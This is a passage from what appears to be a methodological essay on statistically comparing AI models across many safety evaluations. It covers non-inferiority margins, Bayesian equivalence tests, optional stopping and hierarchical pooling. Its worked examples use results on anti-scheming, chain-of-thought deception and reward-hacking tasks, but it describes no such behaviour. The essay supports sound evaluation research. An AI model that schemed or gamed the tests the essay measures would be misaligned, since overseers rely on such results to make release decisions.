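Jagadeesh and colleagues report three significant regressions but do not name the tasks or give the size of the losses. They also do not name the one task on which the model trained only on health conversations got significantly worse, and their blog post mentions none of these four regressions. The first three are probably not among the ten internal health and mental-health evaluations, because the paper reports no significant regressions on those.

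We can't tell from the mean gain of 9.1 points how bad the losses were on the three tasks that got worse. If the treated model had lost 30 points on each, a quite plausible average gain of 11.4 points on the other 50 tasks would have produced the same mean (own calculation). The losses could equally well be 2 points each on tests of minor faults.

To weigh the three losses, a reader would need the names of the tasks, both models' scores, and the intervals. The scores matter because a fall from 0.99 to 0.96 quadruples the failure rate, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.47 hardly changes it. It would also help to know whether the three tasks test related behaviour, since three losses on honesty tests would suggest a real side effect. If the health-only model also got worse on one of these tasks, bad luck in a single run would be a less likely explanation. The 20 tasks without a significant difference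 need intervals too, because the true loss on any of them could be larger than its margin.

### Adding up harms or setting limits

Even with all this information, the developer needs a rule for combining the tasks. One approach is to minimise expected harm, using the mean failure rate weighted by exposure and severity. A small loss on one task is then acceptable if the gains elsewhere prevent more harm. We would want to decide this way if we knew the weights and the failure rates.

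Often we know neither, and the uncertainty is greatest for the failures that matter most. Suppose that, per million conversations, an intervention prevents 1,000 bad medical answers and the model receives 100 requests for help with weapons. The baseline never helps with these requests, and the treated model refused all 300 of them in testing. Its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1 per cent, which means up to one extra case of help with weapons per million conversations. If such a case is 100 times as bad as a bad medical answer, the intervention is clearly worthwhile. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the intervention does more harm than good unless the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, and 300 trials are too few to show that (own calculations).

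*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the upper limit for every unknown rate compounds the pessimism when the limits are combined. With ten kinds of failure and 300 clean trials of each, the ten limits add up to 10 per cent, but the trials together show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the ten rates add up to no more than about 1 per cent (own calculation). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing decisions on the full posterior distribution, with all available information in the prior.

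The alternative is a worst-case rule, which accepts an intervention only if no task gets worse by more than its margin. Evaluators then don't have to decide how much improvement on medical advice would make up for a decline on weapons. Li and Zhao take a similar view of agents. They want separate scores for doing the task, staying within the user's permissions and resisting attackers, and they write that a method is "not an improvement" if it raises one of these scores by lowering another.

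Under a worst-case rule, a worse result on any one task is enough to reject an intervention. The rule could reject an intervention that prevents thousands of harmful answers because the model asks a few more unnecessary questions, leaving the baseline's failures in place. It also rewards developers for running fewer tests, since each additional task is another chance for the intervention to fail.

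Medicine uses both approaches. The European Medicines Agency doesn't let researchers widen a margin because they expect other benefits, but in its final assessment it may accept a modest loss of efficacy if the trial has demonstrated an important advantage elsewhere. AI developers could sensibly apply the worst-case rule to a short list of tasks that test for catastrophic failures, named in advance with strict margins, and weigh everything else by expected harm. With five tasks on the list and 95 per cent power on each, a harmless intervention would pass them all 77 per cent of the time (own calculation, assuming independence), compared with 7 per cent for 53 tasks. If a task on the list fails only because its interval is wide, the developer should test more items. If the whole interval lies below −Δ, the developer should not release the model, however large its gains on the other tasks.

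## Posterior probabilities and differences too small to matter

A non-inferiority margin defines how large a loss is tolerable, but not how large a gain must be to matter. OpenAI's treated model gained 0.2 points on anti-scheming and 21.8 on impossible coding, and a win count records each as one win. In *Time for a Change* (2017), Benavoli, Corani and colleagues urge researchers to replace significance tests with the probability that one method beats another by enough to matter. Their co-author Janez Demšar had recommended the Wilcoxon test, a significance test, to the same field in 2006.

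### The case against significance tests

Their main example compares the accuracy of two classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement called AODE, on 54 data sets. They raise four main objections.

Readers want to know the probability that one method is better. A p-value is not that probability, but the two can be numerically linked. With a suitable flat prior, the posterior for a mean effect is the same t distribution that the t-test uses. For the 13 effects from OpenAI's check on refusals, the p-value of 0.004 corresponds to a 99.8 per cent probability that the mean effect is positive (own calculation). In simple cases, therefore, a Bayesian analysis adds no new number, but it lets analysts who accept the prior interpret the t-test result as a probability about the effect.

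A difference is almost never exactly zero, so a null hypothesis of no difference is almost always false, and a large enough sample will reject it. This objection to significance testing is strong when comparing two trained checkpoints but weaker when evaluating a training method, because a method that does nothing useful may have an average effect so close to zero that the null hypothesis is a good approximation.

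A p-value also depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the sample. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers that differed very little on a hepatitis data set. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of their 100 accuracy measurements and 0.048 with all 100. Similarly, a 5-point gain on the invented task with 400 items has the same p-value as a half-point gain on 40,000 such items (own calculation).

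A non-significant result is not evidence that two methods are equivalent. The p-values for data sets about hearing disorders (0.62) and breast cancer (0.60) were almost the same, even though nearly all the measured differences were within 1 point on the first and varied much more on the second.

### A region of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues replace the hypothesis of exact equality with a region of practical equivalence, the range of effects too small to matter. For classification accuracy they choose −1 to +1 point, and they note that other fields may need a different range. The posterior then gives the probabilities that the effect is below, inside or above this region. On a data set about stored squash, for example, the probability was 0.79 that AODE was better than naive Bayes by more than 1 point, 0.13 that naive Bayes was better by more than 1 point, and 0.09 that the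 two were practically equivalent.

They draw a conclusion only if one of the three probabilities exceeds 0.95. This threshold follows from treating a wrong conclusion as 20 times as bad as drawing none. A developer who considers false claims of safety especially harmful could set a higher threshold.

Significance tests found a difference between naive Bayes and AODE on 19 of the 54 data sets. The Bayesian analysis confirmed a difference of practical size on 14 of these, found equivalence on one and left four undecided. Of the 35 non-significant results, it classified six as equivalent and left 29 undecided.

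A comparison of all ten pairs of five classifiers showed a similar pattern. Of 341 non-significant results, 74 were equivalences, but 40 of those came from a single pair, a decision-tree program and a modified version of it. Without that pair, the share of equivalences falls from 22 to 12 per cent (own calculation). A region of practical equivalence makes it possible to conclude that two models are equivalent, but there are often too few data to do so.

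The limits of the region should come from outside the experiment. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre scale. The smallest difference that matters clinically is 9 millimetres, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". For an AI model, the limit could be the smallest change in failures that would alter a release decision. Like a non-inferiority margin, it should differ between tasks.

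Differences small enough to count as equivalent can also add up to a real loss. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025), a comparison of models used in chemistry, points out that two models may each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, each 1.5 points less safe than its predecessor. With an equivalence region of ±2 points, every release could pass as equivalent to the one before it, but the fifth would be 7.5 points worse than the model that preceded the first release. A developer should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed reference.

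### The Bayesian sign test

The Bayesian sign test applies the region to a whole table. It estimates three shares among tasks of this kind: the share on which the treated model is worse by more than the region allows, the share on which the models are equivalent, and the share on which the treated model is better. The posterior for these shares is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to 1:

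(θ_worse, θ_equivalent, θ_better) ~ Dirichlet(n_worse + s_worse, n_equivalent + s_equivalent, n_better + s_better)

Each n is the number of tasks with that outcome. Each s is the weight of the prior, expressed as a number of imaginary tasks. For the 13 effects and a region of ±2 points, the test works as follows:

1. Sort the effects into the three outcomes. None is worse, five are equivalent and eight are better.
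2. Add the prior. We give it the weight of one task and place it on "equivalent", which makes the counts 0, 6 and 8.
3. Draw a set of shares from the Dirichlet distribution. One draw might be 0, 0.38 and 0.62, and the next 0, 0.55 and 0.45.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times, and record how often each share is the largest.

"Better" is the most common outcome in about 71 per cent of the draws (own calculation). That is far from conclusive, although the ordinary sign test gives a p-value of 0.003 for the same 13 effects.

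The results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The ordinary sign test compares 12 gains of any size with one loss. The analysis with the region compares eight gains of more than 2 points with five smaller differences. A frequentist who made that second comparison would find that 13 coin tosses produce at least eight heads with probability 0.29, which is exactly 1 − 0.71. A Bayesian who dropped the region and counted the imaginary task as a loss would get a probability of 0.998 that gains are more common than losses, which is 1 minus the one-sided p-value of the ordinary sign test (own calculations). The treated model is therefore very likely to do better on most tasks of this kind, but we can't say with much confidence that it does so by more than 2 points.

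The width of the region makes a large difference (own calculations):

| Region | Worse | Equivalent | Better | Probability that "better" is most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 0 | 2 | 11 | 0.99 |
| ±1.5 points | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.95 |
| ±2 points | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0.71 |
| ±3 points | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0.50 |

Two tasks, with gains of 1.6 and 1.8, account for most of the drop between ±1.5 and ±2 points. If each effect has a standard error of 3 points, as we assumed earlier, we can't be confident which side of the threshold either task's true effect is on. The sign version ignores this uncertainty because it uses only the observed effects, but hierarchical models can take it into account.

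The prior also matters when there are only 13 tasks. With the region at ±2 points, moving the prior's imaginary task from "equivalent" to "worse" raises the probability of "better" from 0.71 to 0.80, because "equivalent" then has a lower count. Moving it to "better" instead raises the probability to 0.87 (own calculations).

More seriously for safety, placing the whole prior on "equivalent" makes the posterior rule out harm on any future task, since none of the 13 tasks got worse by more than 2 points and the count for "worse" is therefore zero. Thirteen tasks can't justify this, because if they were a random, independent sample, the treated model could still be worse on up to 21 per cent of such tasks, with 95 per cent confidence (own calculation). An analyst who uses this test for safety should put some prior weight on "worse".

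### The Bayesian signed-rank test

The sign version ignores the size of an effect once it is outside the region. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test, which works with the averages of pairs of effects:

1. Include an imaginary effect of zero as the prior.
2. Draw random weights for all the effects from a Dirichlet distribution, so that they add up to 1.
3. For every pair of effects, including each effect paired with itself, multiply the two weights and check whether the average of the two effects is below, inside or above the region.
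4. Add up the products for each outcome to get the three shares.
5. Repeat with new weights, and record how often each share is the largest.

If r is the upper limit of the region, the share for "better" in one draw is

θ_better = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j × [1 if (d_i + d_j)/2 > r, otherwise 0]

For the 13 effects with a region of ±2 points, the probability that "better" is the most common outcome is about 0.96 (own calculation) in the signed-rank version, compared with 0.71 in the sign version. The signed-rank version gives much more weight to the large gains because any pair containing one of the seven largest averages above 2 points, even if the other effect is the single loss.

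The same thing happens with naive Bayes and AODE. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about one in a million, and the Bayesian signed-rank test with a region of ±1 point gives a 90 per cent probability that AODE is practically better. But AODE is ahead by more than 1 point on only 24 of the 54 data sets, behind by more than 1 point on three, and within 1 point on the other 27. The Bayesian sign test would give a probability of only about 31 per cent to AODE and about 69 per cent to "equivalent" (own calculations). The two tests also differ in the documentation example for *baycomp*, a software package that implements them, with probabilities of 0.76 and 0.60 for the same classifier.

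As with the ordinary tests, the sign version is the right choice when the tasks' scales are not comparable. It uses only whether the intervention helped, hurt or made no practical difference on each task, so each task can have its own region of practical equivalence.

The region's advantage is clearest when a difference is consistent but tiny. The Wilcoxon test finds a significant difference (p < 0.001) between the decision-tree program and its modified version, while the Bayesian signed-rank test gives a probability of almost 1 that they are practically equivalent. Both results are correct, but the second is more useful to someone choosing between the programs.

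Researchers have begun to use these tests on language models. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares methods of finding and changing features inside language models. It treats differences within ±0.01 as too small to matter and leaves a comparison unresolved unless one probability exceeds 0.95. It counts each combination of model and task as one observation, so hundreds of examples within a task don't count as hundreds of independent results. But results for several models on the same task may be related. The Bayesian tests, like the ordinary ones, assume independence, so entering each of the 13 tasks twice would raise the Bayesian sign test's probability for "better" from 0.71 to 0.84 (own calculation).

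### Frequentist replies

Frequentists can accept most of these objections and still keep their methods. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, also criticises researchers who treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens proposes two one-sided tests, one to reject effects below the region's lower limit and one to reject effects above its upper limit. If both are significant at the 5 per cent level, which happens when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the region, the analyst concludes that the effect is practically equivalent to zero.

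Lakens applies this to a failed replication of a finding that exposure to organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The two groups differed by 0.03 on a seven-point scale, and the tests rejected any difference larger than 0.384. An ordinary confidence interval can also show that an effect is large enough to matter. For the 13 effects, the 95 per cent interval for the mean runs from 2.4 to 9.9 points, entirely above the region of ±2. This doesn't conflict with the Bayesian sign test, because a few large gains can raise the mean without making large gains the most common outcome.

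Frequentist and Bayesian tests of equivalence may differ less in practice than in principle. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, compared frequentist equivalence tests with two Bayesian procedures. One checks whether the most credible values lie inside the region of practical equivalence. The other uses a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They simulated 25,000 data sets in each of 1,836 scenarios and adjusted the procedures to have the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence. The Bayesian procedures and the best frequentist test then detected true equivalence almost equally often. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) links the two Bayesian procedures by calculating the Bayes factor from the same posterior draws.

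*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for rankings of language models. It uses a Dirichlet prior for answers that may be correct, partly correct or refused. When that prior is uniform, the Bayesian estimates rank models in exactly the same order as plain averages. The paper also advises against naming a winner while the credible intervals overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference at the usual 5 per cent level, because when two independent 95 per cent intervals of equal width just touch, an ordinary test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.006 (own calculation).

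A stronger argument for frequentist methods is that their error rates don't depend on a prior. If the assumptions of a test at the 5 per cent level hold, it makes false claims at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the true effect is. A Bayesian threshold of 0.95 doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the treated model is truly better by more than 2 points on exactly half of all tasks of this kind and equivalent on the rest. With 13 tasks and the imaginary task counted as "equivalent", the Bayesian sign test needs ten "better" results to pass 0.95, which happens 4.6 per cent of the time. With the imaginary task counted as "better", it needs only nine, which happens 13 per cent of the time (own calculations).

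Frequentists can also object that the analyst may choose the region and the prior to suit the result. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models* widened its region to cover win probabilities between 0.35 and 0.65, beyond the recommendation it otherwise followed, to reduce false claims of superiority among many models. It acknowledged that this made equivalence easier to declare.

*SELU* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models understand software engineering, calculated the region from the results, as ±0.1 times the observed standardised difference between two models. The region therefore narrows as the models' average scores get closer, and has no width if they are equal, which makes equivalence hardest to establish when it is most plausible. Campbell and Gustafson object to any margin that depends on the observed data, including Lakens's suggestion of measuring it in observed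 standard deviations.

But frequentists have the same freedom when they set a margin. If theory and practice give no guidance, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. The European Medicines Agency would not allow this, because it has a rule against choosing a margin for its feasibility.

An analyst could choose a region and prior that give a convenient result, which is a good reason to fix both before testing, but not a reason to avoid them. Testing only against zero is also a choice, because it counts a gain of any size. The best protection is to publish every effect along with the results for two or three regions and priors, so readers can see whether the conclusion changes, as it does for the 13 effects.

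### Stopping when the result looks good

Benavoli and colleagues also object that p-values depend on what the researcher intended to do. Suppose a developer tests a useless intervention on a batch of items, checks the p-value, and adds another batch if the result is not significant. With up to five equal batches, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 per cent to about 14 (own calculation). Using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data is called optional stopping.

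A frequentist has to include the stopping rule in the calculation. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* calls failing to do so "really no better than making up data". The developer can still look at the results early, but needs a stricter p-value threshold. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each look keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 per cent (own calculation).

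The posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, as long as the rule is based only on the data already seen. Such a rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor for every possible effect, and that factor cancels when the posterior is calculated. Two developers with the same data and prior will therefore reach the same posterior, even if one of them planned to stop at the first good result.

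de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, test what this is worth in practice. They start from a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, in which half the experiments had no effect and the other half had effects drawn from the prior. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or there were 25 observations. The odds remained accurate. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other.

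But this accuracy is an average over effects drawn from the prior, and most analysts use a default prior for convenience, not because they believe it. de Heide and Grünwald show that the odds can then be misleading for the effects that actually occur, and that for some default priors Rouder's check is not even defined. When the intervention is useless, a developer who uses a flat prior and stops as soon as either model has a 97.5 per cent probability of being better makes a false claim 14 per cent of the time over five looks, as often as one who stops at a p-value of 0.05 (own calculation). This happens even though the stopping rule doesn't change the posterior, because the flat prior treats an effect close to zero as no more likely than a huge one.

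Some Bayesian methods do limit this error. If the null hypothesis fully specifies the distribution of the data and the prior under the alternative is fixed in advance, the Bayes factor against a true null hypothesis averages 1 at every look. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks. A developer who expects to stop early can use such a Bayes factor or a frequentist plan with stricter thresholds, and should publish the stopping rule either way.

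Stopping early can save a lot of testing when the aim is precision. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, ask a model the same prompts repeatedly and keep a posterior for each prompt's success rate. After each answer, their method picks the prompt whose next answer should reduce the overall uncertainty most. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43 to 44 per cent fewer answers than spreading them evenly across prompts. It brought little benefit on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, because the model refused nearly all of them with similar consistency. Hariri and colleagues similarly suggest adding trials until the credible intervals reach a width fixed in advance. Such a rule gives a developer little opportunity to stop at a lucky moment, because it depends on the estimates' precision and not on which model is ahead.

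The Bayesian argument covers only decisions based on data that the analysis includes. If a developer adds a task because an unreported pilot suggested that the treated model would win on it, that decision depends on information the posterior leaves out, so the stopping factor no longer cancels.

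## Hierarchical models and the effect on a new task

Unlike the Bayesian sign test, a hierarchical model separates measurement error from real differences between tasks. It can then improve the estimate for each task and predict the effect on an untested task.

### From two assumptions to an estimate

The basic model has two lines:

d_i ~ Normal(θ_i, s_i²)

θ_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

In the first line, the observed effect d_i varies around the task's true effect θ_i with standard error s_i. In the second, the true effects vary around their mean μ with a standard deviation of τ, the between-task spread.

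Suppose for now that we know μ and τ. The plausibility of each value of θ_i is then the product of two bell curves, one for each line. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

−(d_i − θ_i)²/(2s_i²) − (θ_i − μ)²/(2τ²)

At the most plausible value the derivative is zero, so (d_i − θ_i)/s_i² = (θ_i − μ)/τ². Solving for θ_i gives

θ̂_i = w_i d_i + (1 − w_i)μ, with w_i = τ²/(τ² + s_i²)

This is partial pooling. The weight w_i on the task's own result is the share of the variance in observed effects that comes from real differences between tasks. A task with thousands of items has a small s_i and a weight near 1, so its estimate is almost the same as its own result. A task with 40 items has a much lower weight, and the remaining weight goes to the mean. If τ is zero, every task gets the same estimate, and if τ is very large, each task's estimate is close to its own result. The standard deviation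 of the pooled estimate is s_i√w_i, which is smaller than s_i.

### Random-effects meta-analysis

Medical researchers use the same two-line model to combine trials of one treatment at different hospitals, a method called random-effects meta-analysis. It estimates μ by a weighted mean in which each study's weight is proportional to 1/(s_i² + τ²). When τ is much larger than the standard errors, all studies count almost equally, because even a perfect measurement of the effect at one hospital is weak evidence about the effect at the others.

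The frequentist and Bayesian versions differ mainly in how they treat τ. A frequentist usually picks the single value that best explains the observed spread. If all the standard errors equal s, one simple estimate is

τ² = (variance of the observed effects) − s²

or zero if the difference is negative. A Bayesian gives μ and τ prior distributions and averages over all the plausible values. With many tasks the two versions nearly agree.

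With few tasks, using only the most likely value of τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks, can give very different results from a Bayesian analysis that considers a range of values. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, discuss eight experiments, each in a different school, on coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test. The measured gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. The most likely value of τ is zero, which would mean that coaching worked equally well in all eight schools. The Bayesian analysis also allows for larger values, mostly below 10. It pulls the schools' estimates strongly together without making them equal, lowering the highest from 28 points to 11 and raising the lowest from −3 to 6.

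### The 13 effects, partially pooled

To apply the model to the 13 effects from OpenAI's check on refusals, we need their standard errors. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't give them, but the intervals for their four capability benchmarks imply standard errors from 1.2 to 3.0 points, with an average of 2.0. We therefore assume 2 points for every task here, instead of the more cautious 3 points used earlier (all figures for the 13 effects are own calculations):

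1. The variance of the 13 effects is 38.7.
2. Subtracting 2², or 4, for measurement error leaves 34.7, so τ is about 5.9 points.
3. The weight on each task's own result is 34.7/38.7, or 0.90. Each estimate therefore moves 10 per cent of the way towards the mean of 6.1.

| Task | Observed effect | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding reward hacking | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 11.9 |
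| Mental health | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Anti-scheming | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chain-of-thought deception | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The only loss becomes a small gain after shrinkage, but its 95 per cent interval runs from −3.4 to 4.1, so the direction of that effect is still unknown. If the standard errors were 3 points, τ would be 5.4 and each estimate would move 23 per cent of the way to the mean.

Assuming that every task has the same standard error is a simplification. In the comparison of the health-only model with the baseline, a gain of 3.7 points on misalignment had a p-value of 0.27, which implies a standard error of about 3.4. If the standard error on impossible coding were 6 points, with μ and τ unchanged, the pooled estimate for that task would be 13.8 instead of 20.2.

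The spread itself is also uncertain. With only 13 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for τ runs from 4.0 to 10.1 points.

### An interval for the next task

The 95 per cent interval for the mean, μ, is 2.4 to 9.9 points, the same as in the paired t-test because the standard errors are equal. The interval excludes zero, so if these tasks are a fair sample, the treated model is safer on average.

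The effect on a new task can differ from the estimated mean because the estimate is imprecise and because tasks differ from one another. A prediction interval includes both sources of uncertainty:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE(μ̂)²)

Here the square root is √(34.7 + 1.72²), or 6.1 points. With 11 degrees of freedom, a common choice for 13 tasks, t is 2.20. The interval runs from −7.4 to 19.6 points, so it includes substantial losses. Under the hierarchical model, there is a 17 per cent chance that the treated model is less safe on a new task, and about a 5 per cent chance that it is worse by more than 5 points.

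If "the training generalises" means that it will help in a situation the developer hasn't tested, the prediction interval is the one to report. A user who asks for advice on a new subject gets the effect for that subject, not the average over all situations. The difference between the two intervals grows with the number of tasks. With unlimited tasks, the interval for the mean would shrink to a single point, but the prediction interval would still run from −5.4 to 17.7 if τ stayed at 5.9.

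A rough calculation for all 53 tasks shows the same thing. If the observed effects are normally distributed, a mean of 9.1 points and a win rate of 83 per cent imply a standard deviation of about 9.5. The interval for the mean would then be 6.5 to 11.7 points, but the range for the observed effect on another such task would be −10 to 28. A developer could therefore truthfully report a precise average gain and still be unable to predict the effect on the next evaluation with much accuracy.

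The prediction interval applies to the same two models on a new task. If the models were retrained, it would widen to about −10 to 22 points, assuming the hypothetical standard deviation of 4 points used earlier for shared luck.

The interval also depends on the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. That curve is symmetrical, so an unusually large gain makes large losses look more likely too. Leaving out the impossible coding task, which had the best of the 13 results, would raise the lower limit from −7.4 to −4.0. The data contain no loss of even 1 point, so the estimate of how often serious losses occur comes largely from the assumed bell curve.

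### Analysing many data sets together

In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) compare two classifiers on many data sets. Their model draws the true differences from a more flexible curve, a heavy-tailed Student distribution. It also estimates a separate measurement error for each data set and allows for correlation between the repeated cross-validation results.

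Partial pooling provably reduces the average squared error, from s² for the raw results to ws² for the pooled estimates, where w is the weight on the raw result. This requires a good estimate of the mean and spread of the true differences, but those differences need not follow a bell curve. In one simulation, they clustered around 0.5 and 2 points, and pooling reduced the typical error from 1.9 points to 1.3 with five data sets and to 1.1 with 50 (own calculation from the squared errors). For the 13 effects, pooling would reduce the squared error by only about 10 per cent, because the effects vary between tasks by far more than the assumed measurement error.

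Corani and colleagues also apply a region of practical equivalence to a future data set. They repeatedly draw plausible values of the mean, spread and tail shape, and check for each draw whether the difference on the next data set is most likely to be below, inside or above the region. In simulations with a true average difference of half a point and a region of ±1, the Wilcoxon test found a difference in about 25 per cent of trials with 50 data sets. The hierarchical model never did, and it found practical equivalence in about 40 per cent. However, it was less likely than the Wilcoxon test to detect differences just outside the region.

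For the 13 effects and a region of ±2 points, the basic normal model gives a probability above 99 per cent that "better" is the most common outcome among such tasks. This is easy to misread as the probability that the next task is better by more than 2 points, which is only 74 per cent, with 15 per cent for equivalence and 11 per cent for a loss of more than 2 points. The Bayesian sign test gave a 71 per cent probability that "better" is the most common outcome. The hierarchical model gives a higher probability because it also uses the sizes of the effects and assumes a shape for their distribution.

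Conclusions can depend on the prior for the Student distribution's tails. Two reasonable priors gave probabilities of 0.87 and 0.95 that one classifier was practically better than another. A tenfold change in the upper limits of the priors for the spreads made no difference.

### Models for counts

When a task records only successes and failures, a beta-binomial model can replace the normal curves. The number of successes y out of n items follows a binomial distribution, and the success rates on different tasks follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For given α and β, the pooled estimate is

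(y + α)/(n + α + β)

so α and β work like imaginary successes and failures added to every task. The same formula works for failure rates. With α = 2 and β = 38, which correspond to an average failure rate of 5 per cent, a task with no failures in 20 items gets an estimate of 3.3 per cent. With no failures in 2,000 items, the estimate is 0.1 per cent (own calculations).

Longjohn and colleagues compare the beta-binomial model with the bootstrap on their three simulated tasks. Model A answers exactly half the questions correctly on every task, and so does model B except on the smallest, where it gets 115 of 200 right. The bootstrap interval for A's average score minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero. The beta-binomial interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3, which favours B, the truly better model in this simulation.

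However, most of that conclusion came from the prior, which added about 2,000 imaginary successes and 2,000 failures to each of A's tasks, but about 2,100 successes and 1,900 failures to each of B's. The interval would have favoured B even if B, like A, had answered only 100 of the 200 questions correctly. With A's prior for both models, the original data would give an interval of about −1.0 to 0.8 (own calculations). The example shows that a prior can narrow an interval, but not that hierarchical models are better than the bootstrap at finding the better model.

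The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software fits hierarchical models to log odds. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. Evaluations can be this small because one task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an estimated success rate of 47 per cent on 1,257 coding items and 84 per cent on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all the items would be 78 per cent (own calculation), because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model instead puts overall performance halfway between the two domains.

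The prior in this example would be a poor choice for small samples. It gives a 95 per cent probability that the spread between domains is below 0.2 log odds, yet the two estimates are 1.8 log odds apart. Thousands of items can outweigh such a prior, but with only 20 items per domain and a spread of 0.1, the coding estimate would move about 95 per cent of the way to the mean (own calculations).

Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can be badly wrong with few items, because two wide intervals may coincide while the true difference is large. A developer should calculate the posterior for the difference itself.

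*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior can make wrong estimates stable too.

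All these models need a realistic term for measurement error. Buran and Čadek point out in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than a binomial distribution predicts, especially for agents. They add a parameter for the extra variation, and the resulting model fits the results of a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark much better. If an analyst leaves this variation out, the model counts it as real differences between tasks, so it overestimates τ and pools too little.

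Similar prompts cause the same problem within a task. In tests on held-out data, the clustering model by Llewellyn and colleagues reduced average prediction errors by 4 to 73 per cent. The results still depend on how the clusters are chosen. On one set of attacks, automatic clustering shrank the gap between two models, but clusters based on human judgement reversed it, putting the model with the higher raw rate 3 points below the other.

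### Pooling instead of correcting

Corrections such as Holm's don't change the estimates, but they raise the standard of evidence for calling one significant. Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling usually makes such corrections unnecessary. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's sign or size badly wrong. Noisy measurements produce both errors, because a test with a large standard error often yields a large estimate by chance.

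Partial pooling reduces these errors by moving noisy estimates towards each other. Take two tasks with the same standard error s, and let z be the difference between their effects divided by its standard error. Pooling multiplies the difference by w but its standard deviation only by √w, so z changes by a factor of

√w = 1/√(1 + s²/τ²)

If the tasks hardly differ, τ is small and the factor is close to zero, so apparent differences mostly disappear. The factor approaches 1 as the tasks differ more, which leaves little to correct. Bonferroni's correction, by contrast, depends only on the number of tests.

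Gelman and colleagues tested this by comparing every pair of schools in 1,000 simulations based on the eight schools, with a true spread of 5 points. The classical analysis, without correction, found significant differences in 47 per cent of the simulations, and only 63 per cent of those differences had the right sign. The Bayesian analysis found significant differences in 5 per cent of the simulations, and 89 per cent of those differences had the right sign. With a spread of 10 points, 86 per cent of the significant differences in the classical analysis had the right sign, compared with 96 per cent in the Bayesian analysis.

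Pooling also corrects the inflated score of a winning recipe, which Holm's method cannot do. In the earlier example with ten recipes, the true gains had a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 3, and luck in training had a standard deviation of 4. The winner's measured gain averaged 10.7 points. The weight on the measured gain is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, so the pooled estimate is 3 + 0.36 × (10.7 − 3), or 5.8 points, which equals the winner's average true gain (own calculation). The analyst needs the results of all ten recipes to make this correction.

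The argument works best for differences between tasks. A safety claim usually compares an effect with zero, and pooling towards a positive mean can then make more of the gains significant. With standard errors of 3 points, six of the 13 gains are significant without correction, and four remain significant after Holm's correction. With partial pooling, seven of the 95 per cent intervals exclude zero, treating τ as known (own calculations). The seventh result is legitimate if the other tasks are informative about the effect on that task, but pooling may be less strict than Holm's method.

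Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES needs no correction because one model estimates all the parameters together. But a single model that gave each task its own unrelated effect would produce as many false positives as separate tests. The protection against false positives comes from the pooling, and it depends on two conditions.

The tasks must be exchangeable, which means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect a larger effect on one than on another. Gelman and colleagues consider this reasonable for one outcome measured at several sites, but say that outcomes from very different domains need a more careful model. Safety evaluations are closer to the second case. In OpenAI's study, for example, the mean gain was much smaller on evaluations based on real user traffic than on the others. If a developer has reason to expect such a difference, the model should replace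 μ with a separate mean for each group. The prediction for a new evaluation based on real traffic would then start from 3.6 points instead of the overall 9.1.

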